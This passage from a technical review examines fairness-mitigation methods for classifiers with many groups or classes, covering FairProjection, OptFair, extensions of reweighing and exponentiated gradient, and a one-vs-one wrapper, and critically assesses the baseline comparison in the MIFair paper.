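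Putzel and Lee also found a failure that parity measures can't detect. In simulations with three groups and three classes, when the program minimised the plain error rate, 30% of its solutions stopped predicting at least one class. A class that is never predicted satisfies demographic parity perfectly, because its rate is zero in every group. Giving rare combinations of group and label more weight in the objective reduced the share of such solutions to 0.2%.

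**Multiplying the scores.** Alghamdi and colleagues look for the fair scores that are closest to the original ones. With one common measure of distance, the solution is to multiply each class score by a factor and rescale so that the scores add up to one:

new score of class c = h_c(x) exp(v_c(x)) / Σ_j h_j(x) exp(v_j(x)).

Here h_c(x) is the original score, and v_c(x) combines the multipliers of the fairness constraints. The method, FairProjection, accepts any number of groups and classes. If a person's group is unavailable, FairProjection uses an estimate from another model.

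FairProjection enforces parity on the scores, so decisions drawn at random with those scores as probabilities also satisfy parity, but choosing the highest-scoring class may not. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.4 for hiring, 0.3 for the waitlist and 0.3 for rejection, while in group B 40% of people score 1 for hiring, 30% score 1 for the waitlist and 30% score 1 for rejection. The two groups have the same average scores, but choosing the highest score hires all of A and 40% of B. This may be why Denis and colleagues, who impose fairness on the final choice, report that FairProjection seems to miss exact parity in their tests.

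Alghamdi and colleagues introduced ENEM, a dataset of about 1.4 million records from Brazil's national high school exam, as an alternative to the usual small datasets. They sorted the humanities scores into five classes. In the main multiclass experiment, on 50,000 records, FairProjection reduced mean equalized odds substantially, and by more than adversarial debiasing did, with little loss of accuracy. But the untreated model's accuracy was only 33.6%, against 20% for guessing, so there was little accuracy to lose. The experiment also reduced race from five categories to two, and the five-group version is in an appendix. The comparisons between FairProjection and methods made for binary tasks all used two groups and two classes.

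### The optimal fair classifier for several classes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derived the most accurate classifier within a given fairness limit for any number of groups and classes. Their result covers demographic parity, multiclass equal opportunity and term-by-term equalized odds, and the classifier doesn't need to know anyone's group. For demographic parity it chooses the class c with the highest value of

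p_c(x) + Σ_a λ_{c,a} (1 − q_a(x)/π_a),

where q_a(x) is the probability that a person with features x belongs to group a, π_a is that group's share of the population, and λ_{c,a} is a multiplier for each class and group.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size and the only nonzero multiplier is 0.05, for the waitlist and group A. If someone's features suggest a 90% chance of belonging to A, the bracket is 1 − 0.9/0.5 = −0.8 and the waitlist score falls by 0.04. If the chance is 10%, the score rises by 0.04. If it is 50%, the features give no information about the group and the score stays the same.

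Equalized odds requires more than shifting each class's score. The adjusted score also depends on the probabilities of the other true labels, so the score for hiring changes with the probability that the person's true label is "waitlist".

The proof attaches a multiplier to every constraint. Once the multipliers are fixed, the problem splits by person, and the best decision for each person is the class with the highest adjusted score. The right multipliers minimise the average of those highest scores plus a penalty for large multipliers, which is a convex function. Denis and colleagues had to assume that exact ties between classes almost never happen. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption by letting the classifier choose at random among tied classes. With two classes, their rule again reduces to a threshold. For demographic parity with known groups, it closely resembles the rule of Denis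 and colleagues.

The formula uses the true probabilities, which are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues built two practical versions, both called OptFair. The in-processing version alternates between training a model with a penalty for each type of error and updating the multipliers. The post-processing version estimates the class and group probabilities with separate models and then solves for the multipliers. To make the multipliers easier to solve for, it adds a little randomness to the choice instead of always picking the highest score. Because this version has to estimate the group, its fairness guarantee weakens as the estimated probabilities get worse.

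The experiments compared OptFair with four in-processing and three post-processing methods on Adult, ENEM, CelebA and ACSIncome, a newer census dataset with 1.66 million records. In the plotted trade-offs, OptFair did best overall, with its clearest advantage over the in-processing methods. The comparison left out methods that use a person's group at decision time, including the one by Denis and colleagues, whose rule is the most similar to OptFair's. Adult has only two classes, so three of the four datasets test the multiclass case. The CelebA task has four classes made by combining "smiling" with "big nose", which doesn't correspond to any real decision about people.

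In theory, the method gives the best classifier within a set limit on demographic parity violation, but the practical versions exceeded that limit. In one experiment the limit was 0.001, measured as the largest difference between any group's rate and the overall rate for any class.

| Dataset | Classes | In-processing: accuracy | In-processing: violation | Post-processing: accuracy | Post-processing: violation |
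|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 82.8% | 0.005 | 83.2% | 0.005 |
| CelebA | 4 | 71.5% | 0.016 | 73.8% | 0.017 |
| ENEM | 5 | 29.6% | 0.019 | 27.5% | 0.006 |
| ACSIncome | 5 | 47.0% | 0.026 | 44.3% | 0.055 |

The violations were roughly 5 to 55 times the limit, and the smallest was on the binary dataset. ACSIncome is so large that chance is unlikely to explain a violation of 0.055. Errors in the estimated probabilities are a more plausible cause. Most violations were small in absolute terms, though. Always choosing the highest-scoring class instead of a random one changed the results only slightly.

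Another experiment combined more CelebA attributes to increase the number of groups and classes. It limited the equalized odds violation to 0.05.

| Groups and classes | One-sided constraints | Untreated: accuracy | Untreated: violation | Post-processing: accuracy | Post-processing: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 64 | 75.8% | 0.15 | 75.2% | 0.06 |
| 4 and 8 | 512 | 63.5% | 0.44 | 60.9% | 0.08 |
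| 8 and 16 | 4,096 | 56.3% | 0.71 | 46.4% | 0.26 |

In the smallest setting, OptFair brought the violation close to the limit and lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. In the largest, it lost 9.9 points and the violation was still five times the limit. The in-processing version lost 7.4 points there, with a remaining violation of 0.35. Some of the remaining violation may be noise, since it is the largest of 2,048 measured deviations and some of the 128 combinations of group and true label are probably rare. Zhang and colleagues ran no other mitigation method in this experiment, so it shows how much harder the task becomes for OptFair but not whether another method would do better.

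## What it takes to extend another author's code

Much of the existing code for bias mitigation handles only two groups and two outcomes. An experimenter who wants to use such a method as a baseline with more groups or outcomes needs a port, which is a version rewritten to support them. Some methods can be ported without new mathematics, while others require deriving a new algorithm. Even for the same method, adding groups can require very different work from adding outcomes.

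| Method | Change for more groups | Change for more outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | None, only more weights | None, only more weights |
| Penalty on the gap between two groups | A summary measure in place of the gap | A gap for every outcome |
| Adversary that guesses the group | One output per group | An adversary that sees every class score |
| Group thresholds | An optimiser that sets many thresholds together | A new algorithm |
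| Exponentiated gradient | More constraints | New constraints and a new way of relabelling records |

### Weights, penalties, adversaries and thresholds

Reweighing's formula, P(group) · P(label) / P(group, label), already covers any number of groups and labels. The difficulty is rare combinations. Suppose a group makes up 2% of 5,000 training records, and 30% of all records have a favourable label. If group and label were independent, 30 records would belong to members of the group with a favourable label. If there are only five, or 0.1% of the data, each of them gets the weight

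0.02 × 0.3 / 0.001 = 6.

If five of a group's 100 members have a favourable label and each gets a weight of six, the other 95 get a weight of about 0.74. The effective sample size is then about 43 (the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares), and an error in one of the five favourable labels counts six times as much as it would without weighting. If nobody in the group has a favourable label, the formula divides by zero. With 12 groups and five outcomes there are 60 combinations, so some are likely to be rare or empty. The experimenter then has to cap the weights or merge groups, and either choice changes the method.

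One of the methods that Han and colleagues benchmark adds a smooth version of the demographic parity gap to the training loss. With two groups there is only one gap, but extending the penalty to 12 groups requires choosing a summary measure. Penalising the largest gap corrects only the two most extreme groups at each training step, while penalising the sum of deviations from the overall rate can correct all 12. Both versions equal the original penalty when there are two groups, so both are legitimate extensions of the method, but they can produce different models.

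Adversarial methods train a second model, the adversary, to predict each person's group from the first model's output or internal representation, while training the first model to make that prediction harder. With two groups, the adversary needs one output, the probability of belonging to group A, but with 12 groups it needs 12 probabilities that add up to one. This is a small change in most deep learning libraries, but it affects the tuning. An adversary that has learned nothing has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 with two equally common groups and ln 12 ≈ 2.48 with 12, so a fairness strength that worked for two groups may not suit 12. A group with 1% of the people also supplies only 1% of the terms in the adversary's loss, so errors on that group have little effect on the adversary's training.

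At least one adversarial method, LAFTR, has been extended beyond two groups. Defrance and colleagues took its code from Han and colleagues, whose benchmark covers only two groups, and list the method as accepting categorical sensitive attributes.

Group thresholds are harder to extend. Trying 100 candidate thresholds in every combination takes 10,000 evaluations for two groups and 10²⁴ for 12. In *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) instead treat the choice of thresholds as an optimisation problem. They combine group-specific thresholds with the random changes to predictions that Hardt and colleagues introduced, and set both separately for every intersection of attributes to get the best predictive performance at a guaranteed level of fairness.

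Morina and colleagues measure unfairness by ratios between groups, so they also had to keep small groups from having a rate of zero. One of their remedies, like the Dirichlet prior, adds imaginary people to each group. If it adds one person with a favourable outcome and one with an unfavourable outcome, a group of ten with no favourable outcomes gets a rate of 1/12.

Fairlearn's threshold method still works only for binary decisions. According to the toolkit's *Mitigation* page, the method finds a monotone transformation of the classifier's prediction. It therefore needs a single score that ranks everyone, which a model with three outcomes doesn't have. Multiclass tasks need new algorithms, such as those of Denis and colleagues, Putzel and Lee, and Alghamdi and colleagues.

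### A full extension of the exponentiated gradient method

Boubekraoui and colleagues extended the exponentiated gradient method to more than two outcomes and described each change. Their method, Generalised Exponentiated Gradient (GEG), builds on the code in Fairlearn. According to its documentation, Fairlearn requires labels of 0 or 1 for classification. AIF360 has the same requirement and, according to its *demo exponentiated gradient reduction*, wraps Fairlearn's class. Reusing code this way saves work but also carries the restriction into a second toolkit.

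In the original method's game between a learner and an auditor, each fairness constraint has a multiplier λ_i. The game revolves around the quantity

L = error + Σ_i λ_i (γ_i − ε_i),

where γ_i is the size of violation i and ε_i is the tolerance. The learner chooses a classifier that makes L small, and the auditor chooses multipliers that make it large. With two outcomes, the learner needs one signed number per record, the net benefit of predicting 1 instead of 0. The sign determines the label to train on and the size determines the record's weight. Three outcomes don't fit into one sign, so this step and the constraints both had to change.

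For the constraints, GEG compares each group's rate with the overall rate, separately for every class. With two groups, each class has three rates (group A, group B and overall) and four constraints, whose coefficients form this block of the constraint matrix:

| Constraint | Rate in A | Rate in B | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A not too high | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A not too low | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B not too high | 0 | 1 | −1 |
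| B not too low | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The full matrix repeats the block along its diagonal, once per class for demographic parity and once per pair of true label and predicted class for equalized odds. With three classes, that gives 12 constraints for demographic parity and 36 for equalized odds. GEG can also enforce both conditions together, using 48 constraints.

The employer's classifier from the previous section hires, waitlists and rejects 30%, 50% and 20% of group A, and 30%, 20% and 50% of group B. If the groups are equally large, the overall rates are 30%, 35% and 35%. The classifier violates four of the 12 constraints by 0.15 each, because A's waitlist rate and B's rejection rate are too high, and B's waitlist rate and A's rejection rate are too low. Four other constraints are met with a margin of 0.15, and the four for hiring hold with equality.

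After each round, the auditor updates a running total θ_i for every constraint and converts the totals into multipliers:

θ_i ← θ_i + η(γ_i − ε_i)

λ_i = B exp(θ_i) / (1 + Σ_k exp(θ_k)).

Here η is the learning rate and B limits the sum of the multipliers. Boubekraoui and colleagues use η = 2 and B = 20. All totals start at zero, so each of the 12 multipliers starts at 20/13 ≈ 1.54. These equal multipliers cancel out, so the learner trains on the original labels in the first round. With a tolerance of zero, the first update raises the multipliers of the four violated constraints to 2.02, lowers those of the four constraints met with a margin to 1.11, and leaves the hiring multipliers at 1.50.

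The learner now calculates a weight for each class for every record. The weight is +1 for the true label and −1 for any other class, plus a fairness term that combines the multipliers with the effect of assigning the person to that class. The printed formula adds the person's contribution to each violation, which would raise the weight of a class that the group already receives too often. The method works only if a contribution that worsens a violation counts as negative. With that sign, the fairness term for a member of group A is 0 for hiring, −1.82 for the waitlist and +1.82 for rejection.

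For a person in group A whose true label is the waitlist, the weights are −1 for hiring, 1 − 1.82 = −0.82 for the waitlist and −1 + 1.82 = 0.82 for rejection. GEG changes the label to the class with the highest positive weight, so the learner trains on this record as a rejection. If no weight is positive, a record keeps its true label. The record's importance is its largest absolute weight, here 1, and the program rescales the importances so that they average 1.

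In this second round, everyone in A with the true label "waitlist" is relabeled "reject", and everyone in B with the true label "reject" is relabeled "waitlist". A classifier that learned these labels well would overcorrect, and the auditor would then correct in the opposite direction. GEG ends with a mixture of the classifiers from all rounds, which can satisfy the constraints even if no single classifier does.

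One label and one weight are enough for the learner when there are two classes, but with three they omit the difference between the two wrong answers. In the example, hiring the person would be slightly worse than waitlisting them (−1 against −0.82), but the learner treats both as the same mistake. Boubekraoui and colleagues prove that GEG converges at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds, up to an error τ, which is the learner's distance from the best possible response. This distance includes any error from the simplification, and the theorem doesn't limit its size.

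### What the GEG experiments cover

GEG's definitions allow any number of groups, but the worked derivation uses one binary sensitive attribute with a privileged and an unprivileged group. For K groups, each block would need 2K rows and K + 1 columns. Twelve groups and five classes would require 120 constraints for demographic parity and 600 for equalized odds. The experiments don't test this extension, since each of the ten datasets has a single sensitive attribute and the fairness measures compare two groups. Boubekraoui and colleagues leave intersectional groups to future work.

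Three of the datasets are binary (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit) and seven have more than two classes. Boubekraoui and colleagues compared GEG with six baselines, including an untreated logistic regression, the Blackbox method of Putzel and Lee, and DEMV, which resamples the training data. The table gives the demographic parity gap and accuracy on the multiclass datasets, averaged over ten folds, for the version of GEG trained for demographic parity.

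| Dataset | Classes | Gap: untreated | Gap: DEMV | Gap: GEG | Accuracy: untreated | Accuracy: DEMV | Accuracy: GEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | 3 | 0.117 | 0.054 | 0.075 | 60.6% | 60.3% | 60.9% |
| Crime | 5 | 0.382 | 0.343 | 0.193 | 47.4% | 45.7% | 34.3% |
| Drug use | 3 | 0.213 | 0.084 | 0.082 | 68.7% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Law school | 3 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.018 | 66.6% | 66.1% | 67.3% |
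| Obesity | 5 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 66.8% | 66.5% | 68.7% |
| Parkinson's | 3 | 0.214 | 0.169 | 0.053 | 47.3% | 46.7% | 48.0% |
| Wine | 4 | 0.115 | 0.137 | 0.057 | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.9% |

Averaged over the seven datasets, the gap falls from 0.17 without treatment to 0.13 with DEMV and 0.08 with GEG. GEG lowers accuracy little or not at all on most datasets, but by 13 percentage points on the crime data. The wine result means little, because the untreated model is hardly more accurate than always predicting the most common rating, which would be right 45.3% of the time and would automatically satisfy demographic parity.

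Boubekraoui and colleagues also checked which models dominated others on fairness and F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall. At least one version of GEG dominated the untreated model in 90.5% of cases and DEMV in 66.7%. GEG had an advantage because the comparison included three versions of it and only one of DEMV. The ranking also depended on the underlying classifier. DEMV did best with random forests and GEG with gradient-boosted trees.

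On the binary datasets, GEG's new contribution is the version that enforces both demographic parity and equal opportunity. On Adult, the original method trained for demographic parity reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.185 to 0.018 but increased the equal opportunity gap from 0.140 to 0.269. GEG with both conditions reduced both gaps, to 0.077 and 0.119, though each by less than a version trained for that condition alone.

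### Running a binary method on every pair of groups

It is also possible to leave the method as it is and add a wrapper around it. Kobayashi and Nakao (2020), in *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias*, split people into intersectional subgroups and apply an existing two-group method to each pair of subgroups. With four subgroups there are six pairs, and every person's subgroup appears in three of them. The wrapper collects the three decisions about a person and combines them into a score:

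T = wV + (1 − w)R̄.

The score is wV + (1 − w)R̄, where V is the share of favourable decisions, R̄ is the average predicted probability and w = (K − 1)/K for K subgroups. With four subgroups, w is 0.75. If two of three decisions are favourable and the probabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65. The program then searches for a threshold for each subgroup that maximises accuracy while keeping the disparity below a chosen limit.

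The thresholds are necessary because fairness within pairs doesn't guarantee fairness overall. One model might select 40% of subgroup 1 and 40% of subgroup 2, while another selects 60% of subgroup 1 and 60% of subgroup 3. Combining their decisions can give all three subgroups different selection rates.

The step that the wrapper repeats depends on the type of method. With in-processing, it trains one model per pair. With post-processing, it trains a single ordinary model and one correction per pair. With pre-processing, it uses the votes to relabel the training data, and an ordinary classifier then learns from the new labels. Only the pre-processing version can make decisions without a person's subgroup as input.

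The number of pairs grows from 6 for four subgroups to 28 for eight and 190 for 20. With 20 subgroups, each one belongs to 19 pairs, so an in-processing method would process the equivalent of the whole dataset 19 times. A model for two subgroups of 50 people would have only 100 training records. The wrapper changes only the number of groups a method can handle, so the decision is still yes or no.

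Kobayashi and Nakao tested the wrapper on Adult and COMPAS with four subgroups, using four existing mitigation methods. They measured disparity as the largest deviation of any subgroup from the overall rate. On Adult, an ordinary logistic regression had a demographic parity disparity of 0.28, and every wrapped method reduced it to 0.04 or less. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two true labels, sometimes fell noticeably. It was 0.82 for the ordinary model and 0.74 for one wrapped method trained for equalized odds.

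In every comparison, the methods had lower disparities with the wrapper than without it, but the unwrapped methods received only one attribute at a time. Kobayashi and Nakao argue that there was no stable way to give the unwrapped methods several attributes. Chen and colleagues later ran 11 existing methods on two attributes at once, so a stronger comparison is possible.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the methods inside the wrapper. Kobayashi and Nakao loosened the disparity limit until it had no effect, so that the thresholds were chosen only for accuracy. For adversarial debiasing on Adult, the demographic parity disparity was 0.28 for the ordinary model, 0.17 with the loose limit and 0.04 with a strict one, so the thresholds account for more than half of the reduction. For the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, the equalized odds disparity was 0.19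 for the ordinary model, 0.16 with a loose limit and 0.03 with a strict one, so the thresholds account for about 80% of the reduction. A benchmark that reported these results under the original methods' names would mostly be measuring the wrapper.

### Data loaders, batches, tuning and run time

Extending a method also takes work on the code around it. Han and colleagues report that authors write their methods in different programming languages and frameworks, prepare data in different ways, and rely on packages that are hard to extend. Han and colleagues put data preparation, methods and metrics into one code base, but only for two groups and two outcomes.

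Defrance and colleagues kept the original packages, six of them for ten methods, and wrote three components to connect them:

- The data component supplies each person's sensitive attributes in binary, categorical and parallel format, whichever of these the method uses.
- The method component lets a package act before, during or after training. A pre-processing method returns a changed dataset, an in-processing method can replace the training loop, and a post-processing method returns a function that makes the final predictions.
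- The evaluator calculates performance and fairness for every format and for both scores and decisions.

Even so, they reduced attributes such as age to two values because many of the methods couldn't handle anything else.

Methods such as the one by Monnier and colleagues also need people from every group in each training batch. A group that makes up 1% of the data is missing from about 8% of random batches of 256 records. Equal opportunity only compares people with a favourable label, and if a quarter of the group has one, more than half of the batches contain no such person from the group. Larger batches or deliberate sampling from every group can fix this, but both change the training procedure and may require new settings.

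The experimenter then has to tune the extended method. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* page warns that the original method can converge slowly, is sensitive to its learning rate and tolerance, and retrains the classifier repeatedly. Boubekraoui and colleagues varied the learning rate and tolerance and found GEG stable on most datasets, but not on the crime and obesity data, which have the most classes. Settings that work well for a binary task may therefore not work for a task with many classes.

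Run time also grows. Boubekraoui and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic regression on a laptop in about 2 seconds. GEG took about 10 seconds with one fairness condition and, oddly, only 6 with both. A benchmark repeats this training many times. Fairlearn's version allows 50 rounds by default, so testing five fairness strengths with five random seeds can require 1,250 rounds of training on one dataset. Han and colleagues' 45,079 runs took 14,428 GPU hours, or about 19 minutes each on average.

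These figures measure computing time. None of these researchers report how many hours of programming an extension took, so claims about how much work porting takes rest on judgement. The number of changes gives some indication. Reweighing only needs a way to handle rare combinations, whereas GEG needed new constraints, a new relabelling step and a new convergence proof.

### Testing a port

A port should reproduce the original results when it runs with two groups and two outcomes. The experimenter can run the old and new code on the same data, with the same splits and settings, and compare the results. For reweighing, they should match exactly. In the earlier example with 200 applicants, qualified people must get weights of 0.83 in group A and 1.25 in group B.

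Methods with random elements need a looser comparison. According to Fairlearn's documentation, its exponentiated gradient method randomly picks one classifier from the mixture for every prediction, so it may give the same person different predictions each time. Comparing the mixtures' average predictions removes this source of variation. Mismatched settings can also distort the comparison. The value that limits the multipliers is 0.01 by default in Fairlearn but 0.05 in the GEG experiments, so the limit B is 100 in the first and 20 in the second.

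Boubekraoui and colleagues say that with two outcomes and one fairness condition, GEG is the same as the original method, so they report the two as a single baseline and don't compare them. The constraints are equivalent, but the steps can differ. If the GEG program keeps the constraints for both classes, it has eight instead of the original's four, and the duplicates share the same limit B. With violations of 0.15, the printed update then makes the second round's fairness correction only about 55% as strong as the original's. Both programs should end up with similar classifiers if they run long enough, but a test that requires identical results after each round would fail.

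The variation between folds shows how close a port's results should be to the original's. On Adult, the original method trained for demographic parity left an average gap of 0.018, with a standard deviation of 0.015 over ten folds, so the standard error of the average is about 0.005. If a port left a gap of 0.05 on the same folds, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

In the GEG experiments, Blackbox was right 20.7% of the time on the crime data, which is about as often as random guessing across its five classes of similar size. On contraception it was right 38.4% of the time, less often than a model that always predicts the most common class (42.7%), and its equal opportunity gap was 0.69, compared with 0.22 for the untreated model. Small datasets may explain part of this, since Putzel and Lee also found large losses on held-out data, but a fault in the implementation could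 produce similar results. Running the implementation on Putzel and Lee's original experiments would help distinguish between these explanations.

A check that takes less work is to set the fairness strength to zero, which should turn any in-processing method into the untreated model. Monnier and colleagues report results at this setting for their method and for a baseline they ran with its authors' code. The two methods have identical accuracy and identical scores on both unfairness measures, as they should if both start from the same model and data.

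Passing these tests doesn't show that a port is correct for more than two groups or classes. With two groups, a penalty on the largest gap is the same as a penalty on the sum of deviations, and with two classes, the three versions of multiclass equalized odds are the same. A port that uses an unsuitable penalty or version, or has a fault that affects only the third group, would still pass.

Two further checks run the general code on problems with known answers. The experimenter can add a third group or class that contains nobody, which should leave the binary results unchanged, or split one group at random into two. The halves differ only by chance, so with enough data a correct port should treat them almost alike and give nearly the same results as before the split.

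## Narrowing the task, adapting the baseline or leaving it out

Suppose a researcher has a new method that handles eight groups or three outcomes, but an obvious baseline handles only two groups and two outcomes. The researcher can narrow the task and compare both methods in the binary setting, but this leaves the new method's main advantage untested. Adapting the baseline keeps the task general, but the baseline may do poorly because of how it was adapted. If the researcher leaves the baseline out, readers don't learn how the two methods compare.

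Papers often deal with this choice in a sentence or two. Monnier and colleagues give their reasons at more length in *MIFair* (April 2026), so readers can check each one.

### The argument in MIFair

MIFair is an in-processing method that minimises

prediction loss + η × I(group; benefit),

where I is mutual information and η is the fairness strength. The "benefit" is whatever should not depend on a person's group. For demographic parity it is the decision itself, and for equal opportunity it is the decision among people whose true label is favourable. It can also be whether the prediction is correct, which gives a condition that every group has the same accuracy. Mutual information is defined for variables with any number of values, so the same penalty covers any number of groups and outcomes. The program estimates it by adding up predicted probabilities instead of counting decisions, because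 a count would not change smoothly as the model learns.

In the main experiment on Adult, with eight groups, a strong enough penalty brought the selection rates of every pair of groups within 0.2 of each other. In a task with three outcomes, predicting hair colour in CelebA photographs, the strongest penalty cut mutual information by 96% and accuracy fell by at most 9.1%. These experiments include no other mitigation method, so they can't show whether an existing method would have done as well. Monnier and colleagues defend this with four claims:

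- Existing code and test protocols typically assume one binary attribute and a binary decision.
- Comparing methods in that setting would narrow the study and weaken its main contribution.
- A comparison in the general setting would need "substantial third-party extensions that would confound the comparison".
- Scoring all methods with one family of measures would favour the methods built around it.

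### How well the claims hold up

The first claim is much weaker for groups than for outcomes. Almost all the methods in the benchmark by Defrance and colleagues accept more than two groups. Methods for more than two outcomes were rare when Alghamdi and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022, but more have appeared since. Zhang and colleagues found seven baselines for their multiclass experiments, all published by 2024. These baselines support several fairness notions and don't need a person's group at decision time. Some of them could have been candidates for the hair colour task.

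A paper has room for more than one setting, though the second claim assumes otherwise. *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization* (2023) reports results for two groups and, in an appendix, for four groups defined by race and gender. A two-group experiment would have been especially useful for MIFair because the method generalises an older one, Prejudice Remover, which also penalises mutual information. With two groups and demographic parity, the two methods have the same goal but estimate mutual information differently, so comparing them in that setting would show whether MIFair's estimate is better.

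Monnier and colleagues say that MIFair works just as well for binary comparisons. Their evidence is that the gaps also shrank between pairs of groups that differ in only one attribute, such as White men and non-White men with the same relationship status. But they trained that model on all eight groups and didn't compare it with any other method, so this result doesn't replace a two-group experiment.

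The third claim is partly right. Extensions can confound a comparison, since the wrapper that Kobayashi and Nakao built around existing methods produced much of the improvement by itself. A researcher can reduce this risk by checking that the ported method reproduces the original results in the binary setting, and by labelling it as a port. A faulty port could explain why a ported baseline loses, but doubts about the port matter much less if the baseline wins, because a fault would usually have held it back.

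In *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020) compared their method with older ones on a task with three outcomes. They extended a binary method to this task by training a separate classifier for each outcome against the rest. They state this next to the results, so readers can take it into account.

Even a method's own developers can extend it imperfectly. To estimate how often their model chooses an outcome, Cho and colleagues count the people whose probability of that outcome is above 0.5. This is correct with two outcomes, but with three, someone with probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 receives the first outcome and is largely missing from the estimate. They warn that a naive extension to many outcomes could perform poorly.

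The fourth claim is correct about the danger, but that danger is a reason to report several measures, not to omit baselines. Mutual information and the sum of deviations can give very different weight to small groups. Suppose a classifier selects 24% of people overall. A group with 0.5% of the population whose rate is off by 0.20 adds 0.20 to the sum of deviations and about 0.0005 to mutual information. A group with 40% of the population whose rate is off by 0.02 adds only 0.02 to the sum, but about 0.0004 to mutual information. Training on the sum therefore mainly rewards correcting the small group, while training on mutual information rewards correcting the large one almost as much.

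Monnier and colleagues report both measures in the one comparison they run. A third measure that neither method was trained on, such as the largest pairwise gap, would have made the comparison more neutral.

### One comparison, with 20 groups

The baseline in that comparison is the method of Cho and colleagues, which also adds a penalty to training. The penalty is the sum of the deviations of the groups' selection rates from the overall rate. A selection rate can't be used directly in training, because a small change to the model usually flips no decisions and occasionally flips one. Cho and colleagues therefore use kernel density estimation, which replaces each person's score with a narrow bell curve centred on it, and count the share of the curve above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a curve of width 0.1, a score of 0.45 counts as about 0.31 of a selection and a score of 0.55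 as about 0.69.

The method accepts any number of groups, so Monnier and colleagues could use the original code. The table gives their results on Adult, with groups defined by sex and race. "Strength" is a share of each method's maximum.

| Measure | Method | Strength 0 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.75 | Strength 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | MIFair | 0.846 | 0.834 | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| Accuracy | Baseline | 0.846 | 0.760 | 0.676 | 0.602 |
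| Sum of deviations | MIFair | 1.10 | 0.610 | 0.541 | 0.191 |
| Sum of deviations | Baseline | 1.10 | 0.021 | 0.086 | 0.081 |
| Mutual information | MIFair | 0.0283 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.0045 |
| Mutual information | Baseline | 0.0283 | 0.32 | 0.035 | 0.0054 |

Monnier and colleagues conclude that MIFair has lower mutual information and substantially higher accuracy, while the baseline has a lower sum of deviations. The results at a strength of 0.9 fit this conclusion.

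However, a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone would be more accurate and fairer than the baseline at strengths of 0.75 and 0.9, and about as accurate at 0.5. It would be right about 76% of the time on the version of Adult used in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), where 23.9% of the people in the evaluation data earn more than $50,000. It would also treat every group identically, so both unfairness measures would be zero. Monnier and colleagues plot the accuracy of always predicting the most common label in their main experiment, as a check on MIFair, but not in the comparison with the baseline.

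The same method has been much more accurate elsewhere. Cho and colleagues' own plot for Adult shows accuracies from about 0.83 to 0.86. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) reports an accuracy of 0.840 at a strength of 0.75, with a demographic parity gap of 0.054, and *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) reports 0.784 at a strength of 0.95, with a gap of 0.039. The last two papers compared only men and women, so they don't show how accurate the method should be with 20 groups, but they do suggest that its accuracy of 0.602 comes from this particular set-up.

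The baseline's sums of deviations, which are between 0.021 and 0.086, are also suspiciously small. If a perfectly fair classifier selected 20% of people and was tested on 12,000 people in 20 groups of equal size, chance alone would give it a sum of about 0.25. Groups of unequal size would usually make the sum larger. The simplest explanation is that the baseline gave nearly everyone the same decision. Rejecting nearly everyone would explain the accuracy of 0.760. The lower accuracies could be averages over the five runs, if the baseline rejected nearly everyone in some runs and accepted nearly everyone in others. For example, four runs with an accuracy of 0.76 and one with 0.24 would average 0.656. Results for the individual runs would show whether this happened.

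Small training batches could have caused such a collapse. Cho and colleagues used batches of 512 people in their experiment on artificial data, which had three groups. With 20 groups, a batch of that size has about 26 people per group. For a fair classifier that selects 20% of people, chance differences within one batch would then add up to about 1.2, although the bell curves would smooth out some of this. The untreated model's sum on the test set is only 1.10. When the penalty consists mostly of noise, a model can easily remove it by giving everybody the same decision. Monnier and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiment by training MIFair on the whole training set as a single batch. If the baseline ran with small batches, the comparison would partly reflect the difference in batch size.

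The number of groups is unclear. Cho and colleagues describe four groups on Adult: White men, White women, non-White men and non-White women. Monnier and colleagues write that the original code produces 20. In their other paper, they got 10 groups from sex and race in Adult. The code may differ from the published description, or one of the counts may be wrong.

Some of the mutual information values look like misprints, especially at a strength of 0.5. The baseline's value there is 0.32, more than ten times the untreated model's, although its sum of deviations has fallen from 1.10 to 0.021. If every group's selection rate is within 0.021 of an overall rate of 24%, mutual information can't exceed about 0.002. MIFair's value at the same strength is 0.029, slightly higher than with no penalty, although the penalty is meant to reduce mutual information and the sum of deviations has nearly halved.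 The baseline's 0.035 at a strength of 0.75 is doubtful for the same reason. Monnier and colleagues print the same values in a second version of the paper, so no conclusion should depend on them.

The comparison therefore doesn't establish which method is better. Lenders who want a fairer model without giving up most of its predictive value would be interested in accuracies between 0.76 and 0.846. MIFair has three results in that range and the baseline has none, because the experiment skips every strength between 0 and 0.5. The two penalties are also on different scales, so it isn't sensible to compare the methods at equal strengths. Running the baseline at strengths between 0 and 0.5 and comparing the methods at equal accuracy would be more informative and would need no new code.

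Monnier and colleagues ran their baseline with its developers' code, and the result is still hard to interpret. Differences in batch size, fairness strength and group definitions can confound a comparison even without a third-party extension, so such extensions can explain only some of the difficulty in comparing methods.

### Three exclusions

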